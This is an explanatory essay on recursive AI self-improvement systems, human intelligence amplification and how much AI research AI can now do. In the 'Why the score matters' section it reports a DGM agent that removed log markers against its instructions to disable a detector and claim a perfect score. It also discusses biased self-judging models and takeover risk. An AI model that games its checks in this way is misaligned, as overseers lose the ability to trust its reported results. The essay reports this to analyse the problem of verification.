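| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
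| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) found sensible engineering improvements for its agents. It gave them an editor that could view selected lines and replace short passages. It also had them make several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one. A single DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

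The evidence on whether these gains carry over to a new model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues moved the best SWE-bench agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which had run on OpenAI's o3-mini, barely beat the starting agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 36.8 per cent against 35.6. Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second is weak evidence because the gain is so small.

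### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves programs other than itself. A person supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator program that scores each candidate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop in which AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from a database, prompts Google's Gemini models to modify them, compiles and scores the new versions, and adds the best correct ones to the database. Like DGM, AlphaEvolve preserves variety so that one early success does not dominate the search, for example by evolving several partly separate populations.

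AlphaEvolve has improved some of the programs that help to run and train AI. It found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up one of Gemini's kernels by 23 per cent. A kernel is a small program that carries out a heavily used calculation on a chip. The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the original had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. Engineers would have needed weeks to do this work, which took days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel widely used in transformer models by up to 32.5 per cent, and removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU.

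Later results come from other fields. Signal and Syntax (2026), summarising a May 2026 account by Google DeepMind, reports that AlphaEvolve improved a program for detecting genetic variants so that it made 30 per cent fewer errors. AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid, raising the share of cases in which the network found a workable plan from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an updated post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

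AlphaEvolve's method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Better products and better improvers

A system can produce better and better programs without getting better at improving them. AlphaEvolve gains nothing from its genetics program or grid planner, but its faster kernel helps it by shortening Gemini's training. This leaves more computing power for training the next Gemini, and Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's changes. The effect is small so far. If each new generation of Gemini cut another 1 per cent from training time, halving it would take 69 generations. Autoresearch is further from a closed loop, since the tiny model it trains could not replace the agent that edits the script.

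The Gödel machine would improve the part of itself that makes improvements, but it exists only in theory. DGM comes closest in practice, because its agents edit their own code. Zhang and colleagues argue that self-modification is a coding task, so an agent that scores higher on coding should also be better at modifying itself. Their comparison partly supports this. SWE-bench scores rose by 30 points with the full system and by 19 when the original agent made every change, so letting agents modify themselves seems to have added 11 points. It also raised the share of modified agents that could still edit code from 32.5 to 51.3 per cent.

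*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) explains a weakness in this comparison. Suppose any improver would raise agent A's score by 0.1 and agent B's by 0.8. If an early improver worked on A and a later one on B, the later one would look eight times as good, even though the two are equally skilled. The versions of DGM with and without a changing improver soon had different agents to work on, so some of the 11 points may come from having better agents to start with.

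Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, in which the earlier and later improvers each work on the same starting system with the same budget. For DGM, this would mean asking the first and final agents to each improve the same third agent. They found 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, and only 4 had run such a test. Better improvers may well be common, but few researchers have shown that they have one.

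DGM also leaves much of the loop to humans. Its designers fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and they kept the model's weights unchanged. They say agents could in principle rewrite their own training scripts to produce a new model, but the designers left this out because of the cost.

### The systems of 2026

Researchers have since loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform. This comes closer to measuring what a self-improving system needs, since an agent that is mediocre at coding might produce better descendants than the current best agent.

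Hyperagents, another successor from 2026, can also edit the procedure that produces modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this improved performance in several domains. DGM's argument that a better coder is a better self-modifier holds only when the task is coding. An agent that gets better at reviewing essays does not automatically get better at editing its own software, so outside coding the procedure that produces modifications has to be improved separately.

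Hyperagents may be the most fully self-modifying of these systems, but autoresearch acts more directly on how models learn. Their results do not show which is strongest, because the systems use different models, tasks and budgets. None of them automates every step of self-improvement, and in July 2026 Schlak reported that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. Jeff Clune, who helped design DGM and has since co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence, told Schlak there was about a 10 per cent chance of a self-improving AI within two years and 50 per cent within five.

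### A five-level roadmap

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It ranks systems by how much of the improvement process the AI controls. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the levels:

| Level | What the AI controls |
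|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finding its own weaknesses and deciding how to fix them |
| 3 | What it learns next |
| 4 | How it adapts after deployment |
| 5 | The design of the improvement process itself |

The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels. Three-quarters were at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 per cent, or about 29 papers, were at Level 5. The level records what a system is allowed to change, not how well it does so, and an AI could redesign its improvement process and make it worse. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the roadmap separates "structural" from "effective" recursion, which allows for this possibility. The roadmap describes sustained gains over successive generations of models as an unsolved problem.

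At Level 5, people may still set the objectives, protect the tests, grant computing power and veto a release. A high level also does not imply fast improvement, since an AI in full control of a three-year process would improve more slowly than a human team with a good Level 1 assistant.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap from November, classifies improvements separately by which part of a system improves and who drives the improvement, rather than ranking them all on a single scale. It also distinguishes optimisation within a single task from changes that persist, and both from recursive self-improvement.

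### Why the score matters

Autoresearch discarded about 97 per cent of its edits and still made progress, because each trial took only five minutes. If each had taken a month, 700 trials in a row would have taken 58 years. When attempts can be scored quickly, a system can make up for poor judgement by making many of them. This is one reason the five-level roadmap treats coding as the clearest route to recursive self-improvement. Software tests give immediate feedback, while results in robotics, science and medicine are slower and more expensive to obtain.

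A noisy score can mislead even when the system isn't gaming it. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which has any effect, and accepts each one that beats the current best score. Chen and colleagues calculate that it will accept about four of them if the random errors are independent. If the errors are also normally distributed, the final score will exceed the first by about 2.5 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of two percentage points, the score will rise by five points even though nothing has improved. Testing the final version on new tasks would, on average, show no gain.

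DGM's Polyglot results show a similar gap. The best agent improved on the first by 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The search score therefore exaggerated the improvement, although most of it was real.

New tasks do not help when the judge is biased. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model learned from its own judgments of its answers. The model approved more and more of them, while a hidden check found no increase in accuracy. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so a second AI judge would not have exposed the problem. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task the changes were meant for.

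An agent may also interfere with the scoring. In one DGM experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce a fault in which agents claimed to have used a tool when they had not. Their detector relied on special markers in the logs. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions. This disabled the detector, so the agent earned a perfect score without fixing the fault. People noticed because they read the code. Without that inspection, the loop would have kept this agent as its best and used it as a parent.

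Researchers can guard against these errors by keeping some tasks out of the search, using an independent judge and repeating the whole loop, but many do not. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 60 per cent tested on tasks that had played no part in selection, and 22 per cent checked the results of at least two full reruns. An AI assistant did most of the classifying, and the true figures may be lower, since they were 45 and 14 per cent in a random sample that a person also classified.

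The computer scientist Zitong Yang told Schlak that verification is the main obstacle to autonomous systems, because AI is still poor at judging its own results. People also have to decide what the score should measure, which can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often noticed a missing constraint only when they saw the results.

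## How AI could help raise human intelligence

Autoresearch can test a code change in five minutes, but it may take months to find out whether a treatment has made a person better at solving problems. If the treatment changes an embryo, finding out takes most of a childhood. AI could speed up much of the research behind human enhancement, such as the design of drugs, implants and gene editors, but the total time saved depends on how long the other steps take, including this testing.

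The usual aim is to raise general ability, the common factor behind people's performance on many mental tests. IQ tests estimate it on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

### Thinking for people or helping them think

A student who copies a proof from a chatbot gets no better at mathematics. If the chatbot finds the gap in her own attempt and leaves her to repair it, she may do better on the next problem without help. One test of whether a tool has improved someone's own ability is to take it away and set unfamiliar problems. Pen and paper fail this test, since most people can't multiply large numbers without them, but the person using them still does the reasoning. So it also matters who does the difficult part while the tool is in use.

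Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI alignment researcher who now works on human enhancement, surveys the field in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). His examples of support for thinking include devices such as search engines, mental techniques such as mathematical proof, and ways of organising people, such as the system programmers use to combine changes to shared code. He doubts that any of these will produce large gains, because thinking happens out of sight. Nobody can find a fault in a habit of thought and send everyone the fix, as programmers can with code. He also rejects language models as a route to genius.

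Of the ways to raise intelligence, schooling probably has the best evidence. It raises scores on intelligence tests, although it is unclear how general and lasting the gains are. AI tutors could bring one-on-one teaching to many more people, which might help them reach their potential without raising the limit of what the most able people can do.

In the short run, AI that does the thinking can be far more useful than AI that raises human intelligence. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together, but their success is no evidence that Alpöge could now do more alone. Such a partnership also stops helping once the AI is better than the person at every part of the work. Someone whose own ability has risen keeps the gain and can use it to judge whether the AI's work is right.

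### Algernon's law

Algernon's law holds that if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but did not, the change would either have no effect on reproductive success or harm it. The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes the mouse, and then a man, highly intelligent, but the effect wears off.

If slightly more of one brain chemical would make people cleverer, the extra amount probably has a hidden drawback. Without one, a mutation that produced the extra chemical would eventually have appeared and, if intelligence helps people survive and have children, spread to nearly everyone over many generations. People do not already have the extra chemical, so if it has no drawback, either no mutation could produce it or cleverer people did not in fact have more children.

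Benson-Tilsen lists several ways round the law. One is to accept a drawback that no longer matters. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce, but would hardly be a problem for someone with plenty to eat. Another is to pursue something that people may want but evolution did not favour. Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2026), suggests in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* that the brain may explore new ways of thinking in childhood and settle into using them in adulthood. That would suit practical life, but a scientist might prefer to keep exploring.

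Engineers can also use materials that evolution never had, such as metal wires, and selection in a laboratory can be much stronger than in nature. Each generation adds slightly harmful mutations, which natural selection removes slowly, so everybody carries some. Choosing among many embryos or cells could remove more of them at once. Evolution may also be unfinished. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), where HIA means human intelligence amplification, remarks that *Homo sapiens* is only a quarter of a million years old and may be barely past the minimum intelligence that technology requires.

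The law applies most strongly to drugs that increase or decrease something the brain already regulates. It applies less to electrodes, which no mutation could produce, and to gene variants that some healthy people already carry.

### Drugs and brain stimulation

Stimulants such as caffeine change the activity of the brain's signalling chemicals and make people more alert. Brain stimulation passes a weak current or magnetic pulses through the skull, which changes how readily neurons fire. Both can help a tired or distracted person, but there isn't good evidence that either helps a rested person solve harder problems.

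Benson-Tilsen counts an improvement as genuine only if people get better at solving hard problems. Staying awake longer, feeling happier or scoring higher on a test without getting better at other work would not qualify. This standard is hard to check, because people often do better on an intelligence test when they retake it. Small gains are also hard to add together, as with the pharmacologist's stimulants, and some, such as removing the lead from a city's water, can be made only once.

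A more ambitious idea is to find the few molecules that control large programmes of brain development, and use them to restore a childlike capacity for learning in adults. One possible target is the perineuronal nets, meshes that form around neurons as the brain matures and help fix their connections in place. Loosening them might make an adult brain more adaptable, but might also damage memories or cause mental illness. In April 2026 Benson-Tilsen knew of no such project aimed at a large increase in intelligence.

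### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons with electrodes, and a program translates that activity into an action, such as moving a cursor. Some interfaces also send signals into the brain. Developers mainly want to help people who are paralysed or blind. Restoring movement or sight is not evidence that an interface can raise general ability.

A faster link to a computer might be little more than a convenient keyboard. According to Benson-Tilsen, the basic difficulty is that nobody knows how to write a program that turns neural signals into something useful for the brain's own thinking. He suggests that electrodes could instead connect parts of the brain to one another. White matter, the brain's long-range wiring, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's. This wiring uses a lot of energy and space, so its expansion suggests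 that long-range communication matters for intelligence. Artificial connections might therefore add something brains lack.

The necessary hardware is a long way off. Implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a large effect would probably take more than a million. Each tenfold increase could take several years of research. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, which would be intolerable with a million connections. Linking two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections, though two people in close contact would not be the same as one person with twice the brain. In 2026 he thought Neuralink was on a good commercial path but could not see how the technology would reach far more connections.

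### Gene editing in adults

Gene editing in adults would put variants associated with higher intelligence into brain cells. An editor, usually a protein with a guide molecule, finds a chosen stretch of DNA and changes it. To have much effect, the treatment would probably have to make many changes in a large share of the brain's billions of neurons.

Benson-Tilsen estimates a maximum gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, and calls this optimistic. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is growing. In adults, some of them are no longer active, and the periods when children learn most easily have passed. Some cells would receive no edits, and editors can damage DNA. Nobody has shown that the method raises general ability in people, and in a 2026 notice Benson-Tilsen was still asking for a good way to deliver the editors.

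A trial would also produce evidence slowly. In *FAQ*, his 2026 answer to people who think AI will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement to matter, Benson-Tilsen points out that a year spent testing one volunteer yields one data point. Researchers could run many such tests at once, but they would need many volunteers and a lot of money.

### Choosing among embryos

Genetic enhancement of embryos starts with far more evidence, because billions of people already carry different combinations of genes. Thousands of variants each have a tiny effect on test results. Researchers estimate these effects from the genomes and test results of many people, then add up the effects of the variants a person carries to get that person's polygenic score.

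A couple using embryo selection creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A laboratory tests a few cells from each, and the parents use the resulting scores to decide which embryo to implant. By 2025 this was a commercial service. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes two companies, Genomic Prediction and Herasight, that rank embryos by their expected health. Herasight told customers that most would gain one to four years of healthy life for their child.

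The IQ gain from embryo selection depends on the number of embryos, how much their genes differ, and how well the polygenic score predicts IQ differences between siblings. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* stresses the last two and concludes that selection for a continuous trait has limited value.

If a polygenic score explains 16 per cent of the variance in IQ across the population, its correlation with IQ is √0.16 = 0.4, and the IQs it predicts have a standard deviation of 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. About half of the score's variance lies between siblings, so the predictions for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 6/√2, or about 4.2 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains about 1.54 × 4.2 = 6.5 IQ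 points over choosing at random.

The 16 per cent comes from *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, which reports 16.4 per cent for a reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health study. A rise of one standard deviation in the score predicted a rise of 0.406 standard deviations in the test result across the population, but only 0.355 within families, based on 4,642 pairs of siblings. Part of the score's predictive power among unrelated people must come from differences between families, such as upbringing, which cannot help parents choose among their own embryos.

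| Assumption about the score | Spread among embryos (IQ points) | Gain from best of ten (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Explains 16% of variance and works equally well within families | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Has the effect measured between siblings, 0.355 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Has the sibling effect after correction for test error, 0.448 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| Explains 12% of variance and works equally well within families | 3.7 | 5.7 |
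| Loses half its effect within families | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The correction in the third row is reasonable in principle. The Biobank test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck affects the results, and parents presumably care more about their child's ability than about a score on one short test. The fourth row uses a figure from King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores*, which followed more than 10,000 people from early childhood and found that genetic scores explained about 12 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability by early adulthood. The last row is only an illustration, but *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* gives a reason to consider it, because cognitive and educational traits show the strongest evidence of effects that differ between families and disappear within them.

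The score's developers sell it and keep their method secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce the 16 per cent figure. The score's correlation was only 64 per cent as strong in a sample of African American children, which would reduce a gain of 5.8 points to about 3.7. Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos, and with five, the expected gain falls from 5.8 to 4.4 points. The best embryo may also fail to develop after transfer. No family is guaranteed the average gain, because most of the variation in IQ remains unpredicted.

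AI could improve the predictions. The developers of the new score already used a neural network to fill in missing test results. But the gain from better prediction is limited. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo selection* calculated that selecting from ten embryos would gain about 3 points with the best score of 2016, and about 9 with a perfect score based on the common variants it considered. Each added embryo also helps less than the last. At the measured sibling effect, going from ten embryos to a hundred would raise the gain only from 5.8 points to 9.4.

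### Repeated selection and editing

Larger gains would require making many changes to the genome before a pregnancy begins. In iterated meiotic selection, a laboratory would make cells go through meiosis, the process that shuffles and halves the chromosomes to produce eggs and sperm. It would then combine the cells with the best scores and repeat the process. Another method would use a gene editor to change many variants in a stem cell.

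Benson-Tilsen estimates that repeated selection could raise a polygenic score by more than 10 standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000, if somebody develops the necessary cell culture. With a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, about a third of this would carry over to IQ, a gain of 3.3 standard deviations or 50 points. This would take an average child to about the top one in 2,000. Benson-Tilsen's stated goal in 2024 was many people at seven standard deviations above average, a level expected by chance in about one in a trillion births. Even with a gain of 50 points, only the children of exceptional parents would reach it.

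The main technical obstacle is the epigenome, the chemical marks that help determine which genes are active. A cell can have an excellent genome and still not grow into a healthy baby if these marks are wrong. Scientists do not fully understand which marks are necessary or how to produce them. AI could help find patterns in measurements of the marks and suggest laboratory procedures, but researchers would still have to test those procedures on cells and animals.

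The 50-point estimate also assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up far outside the observed range. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ*, a critic objected that geneticists have evidence only of small, local effects, and that side effects of combining many variants could take decades to measure. Repeated selection makes this worse because each round relies on predicted scores, and no child is tested between rounds, whereas a self-improving coding agent at least attempts some real tasks before the next round begins.

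### Brain emulation

Emulation would copy a person's mind into software. Scientists would work out how neurons behave, scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, and simulate it. The copy would start with the original person's abilities. Engineers could run it faster, duplicate it, or alter one part and compare the altered and unaltered versions on the same task.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so there is no evidence that any of this would work. Benson-Tilsen explains that neuroscientists partly understand what happens in a neuron within a second but know little about processes that take longer than about five seconds, and that the important kinds of thinking depend on those slower processes too. AI could trace neurons through a scan and fit models of their behaviour, but it could not model processes that nobody has measured.

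Another problem is that an imperfect emulation might reason well but want different things from the original person. The structures beneath the cortex play a large part in emotion and motivation, and they are harder to model than the cortex because they are more varied. Such a change in values would resemble the goal drift that could occur as AI systems modify themselves.

Emulation research could also speed up AI. A team that failed to emulate any particular person might still discover how to build a powerful learning system. That system could be larger than a human brain, and its owners could run many copies. Benson-Tilsen considers this so dangerous that he would not support an emulation project unless someone first changed his mind about its safety.

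### What AI could shorten

AI is most likely to save time in design and prediction. It has much less influence over the time people and cells need to grow, heal and learn.

| Route | What AI could shorten | What AI could shorten little |
|---|---|---|
| Software tools | Building tools and fitting them to each user | Practice, and tests of lasting benefit |
| Drugs and brain stimulation | The search for molecules and targets | Safety trials |
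| Brain-computer interfaces | Decoding of neural signals, electrode design | Surgery, healing and learning to use the implant |
| Gene editing in adults | Design of editing proteins and of particles to deliver them | Long checks for cancer and other damage |
| Embryo selection and editing | Genetic prediction, laboratory procedures | Pregnancy and some 20 years of growth |
| Brain emulation | Analysis of scans, models of neurons | Measurement of slow processes in living tissue |

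Suppose embryo editing needed ten years of research and the children needed another 20 to grow up. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the total would fall from 30 years to 21. A drug for adults that needed ten years of research and five of trials would take six years instead of 15. AI would therefore speed up adult methods more, if an effective one exists.

Human enhancement can also be recursive, because more intelligent people might find better ways to enhance the next generation. With embryo selection this loop would be slow, since each generation takes about 25 years. Selecting the best of ten embryos might add 5.8 IQ points per generation, or about 23 points in a century if the effects kept adding up. That would be a great change for a society, bringing the average child to the level of today's top 6 per cent or so.

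An AI loop that took six months would repeat 50 times in a 25-year human generation. If each loop improved AI research by only 1 per cent, the gains would compound to 64 per cent. To keep up, human enhancement would have to achieve the same gain in a single step. Repeated selection of cells in a dish would make each step larger but no shorter, because the resulting people would still have to grow up before they could do research. An effective method of enhancing adults could shorten the human loop to years, although people would still need time to develop new ways of thinking and master a field.

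### Enhancing humans before building smarter AI

Some people who fear that advanced AI will escape human control want to use the slower loop first. Benson-Tilsen favours this, and so do Yudkowsky and Soares, who explain their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It* site. Their case depends on five premises:

1. People could in principle align a superintelligent AI, but today's researchers are not able to.
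2. AI cannot safely do the work for them. An AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and people could not check its answer.
3. Moderately enhanced people could solve it.
4. They would keep ordinary human motives.
5. Governments can stop the race to superintelligence for the years or decades this would take.

To support the third premise, Yudkowsky and Soares compare two kinds of scientist. Alchemists believed they were close to turning lead into gold, and could not tell this belief from real knowledge. Einstein worked out general relativity from few clues, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. Most sciences can survive many failed attempts, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people one or two steps smarter than Einstein might notice their own errors in time.

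Since people with augmented intelligence do not yet exist, one reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* used existing people to test whether greater intelligence brings better strategic judgement. The reader estimates that several million people have an IQ above 145 and argues that, because almost none of them work on the dangers of AI, strategic judgement may have little to do with intelligence. This is some evidence, but able people specialise, and some may have considered the danger and found it exaggerated. A more serious problem is that people with a higher IQ, the trait that geneticists can measure, may be no better at avoiding self-deception. Benson-Tilsen compares the risk to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

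He also has a more general argument, which does not require the enhanced people to solve alignment. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he applies the "reversal test", a check for bias towards the status quo. He argues that making people less intelligent would surely not reduce the danger from AI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best, so more intelligence would probably help. The first premise is questionable because a much less intelligent humanity could not build advanced AI at all. The second is also questionable because, as he notes in the sequel, laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change in ability could leave regulators behind.

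People with enhanced intelligence might choose to build AI instead of making it safe. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes research that scales up proven systems, which requires huge computing clusters, from the search for new principles, which one person can pursue on an ordinary computer. This search depends more on rare ideas, so enhancement would speed it up more, and governments would find it harder to police. Alignment might gain less because its problems are hard to divide among many people and experiments on current systems may reveal little about future ones.

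*HIA and X-risk part 1* replies that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, so greater intelligence should favour good outcomes. It adds that more intelligent researchers might recognise the danger and stop. But the first effect could come too late if researchers develop new AI methods before new safety methods, and the second assumes that researchers will share the paper's view of the danger.

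A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that a child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be "almost totally useless" if AI able to improve itself and take over arrives within 15 years. To show that speeding up enhancement could still help, he assumes that such AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, and that enhancement would make the world safe in 50 years. Bringing that date forward to 40 years would help if AI would otherwise have arrived in between, which has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent.

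With a yearly chance of 10 per cent, the benefit is about 1 per cent, which Benson-Tilsen still considers very valuable. With a yearly chance of 20 per cent, the benefit falls to about 0.01 per cent. These figures also assume that the enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they had a one-in-five chance of success, a 5 per cent benefit would fall to 1 per cent.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI will come so soon, because he thinks present models get most of their abilities from human examples. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens this argument, but not his point that AI needs far more examples than a person to learn something new. Yudkowsky and Soares instead rely on AI companies stopping first, and say that enhancement is not a plan for surviving a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise, which is a claim about politics.

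Estimates of how long the biological work would take differ widely. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant thought that $200 million to $1 billion might produce the technology for strong genetic enhancement within five or ten years, not counting the time for children to grow up. Another guessed that the whole process would take about 50 years, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before attempting more. Actual funding is much smaller. TsviBT reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, planned to give $2 million to $4 million for human enhancement in its 2026 round.

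Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to share everyone else's emotions and basic brain structure, which gives them a much better start toward good values than an AI has. But ordinary human motives include ambition and loyalty to one's own group, and greater ability would make these more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the risk of a power grab, and as safeguards they propose starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly, and having them work in well-designed institutions.

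These safeguards fit adult enhancement, which does not yet exist. They don't fit embryo selection, because an embryo has no behavior from which to judge its altruism. Benson-Tilsen expects genetic methods to work first and assumes that everyone would have access to them, since restricting access would be impractical and unfair. So the most feasible method would not involve choosing people for enhancement based on their character.

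Equal access would be difficult to achieve. Rich families could use an expensive treatment first, and a score that works best for people of European ancestry would benefit others less even if it were free. Parents might also feel obliged to enhance their children so that they keep up with other children. Benson-Tilsen wants cheaper methods and research on scores that work across ancestries.

**Consent and eugenics.** An embryo cannot agree to an experiment that will affect its whole life. Parents already make some irreversible decisions for their children, but few with effects that later generations could inherit. The critic who doubted that genetic effects add up also noted that earlier eugenicists had good intentions, exaggerated their science and appealed to prejudice. Benson-Tilsen replies that eugenics let people in power decide which traits were good, whereas he wants parents to be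 free to choose or refuse. His reply addresses state compulsion better than it addresses exaggerated science, which could harm children whoever makes the choice.

The reader who raised the problem of time suggested reversing the order by building an aligned AI first and then using it to develop human enhancement. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Even if children still took 20 years to grow up, methods for enhancing adults might arrive in a few years rather than decades.

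The two sides disagree mainly about alignment. If today's researchers can align an AI scientist, they do not need enhanced people to make AI safe, and enhancement can follow as one of AI's benefits. Otherwise, the reversed plan depends on an AI that its users have failed to make safe. A narrower AI would partly avoid this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a system restricted to biotechnology might speed up enhancement, since it could design a delivery particle without being able to run a laboratory or build its successor. But they doubt that even people well beyond Einstein's level could solve alignment quickly enough during an arms race, so they would still want the race to stop.

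## How much AI research AI can do now

An AI that speeds up human enhancement, or builds its own successor, has to do a researcher's work. In an AI company, this includes writing and repairing code, running experiments, inventing methods and choosing what to study. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at leading companies and runs some kinds of experiment better than people do. Its record at inventing methods is mixed, and its judgement about what to study is poor. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, which decide what to publish.

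### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures how long a task they can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the method. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR records how long each one takes. A model then attempts the same tasks. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

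The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Success half the time is a low standard for some kinds of work. If a project consists of five tasks with this success rate and each has to succeed on the first attempt, the project will succeed about once in 32 tries. Programmers can often do better, because a failed test shows them that the model should try again. The 27-hour figure covers only tasks with checkable answers, where retrying like this is possible, though models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

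### Engineering

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic accepted into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Claude also finds technical faults. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that was causing the crashes. It finished in about two hours what would normally have been two to three days' work.

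Anthropic chose that example, but it also reports a broader measure. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26 to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged each session, counting it as a success if Claude clearly finished the task without needing correction. Part of the rise could come from engineers learning which tasks to give Claude.

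Agents still often need human help with research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers stepped in at least once on over half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents may have needed more help than a 27-hour horizon would suggest because OpenAI's figures end in July, before the newest models, and because real research tasks probably come with vaguer instructions than test tasks do. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

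According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Faster coding also leaves people with more code to check. Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When the company ran this review on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Human reviewers had missed these bugs.

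### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new model the same small research exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

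This is strong evidence that Claude is better than people at optimising a defined piece of code. It does not mean that Anthropic can train its main models 52 times as fast. The starting code must have left a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already worked hard to optimise the code for large models. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent.

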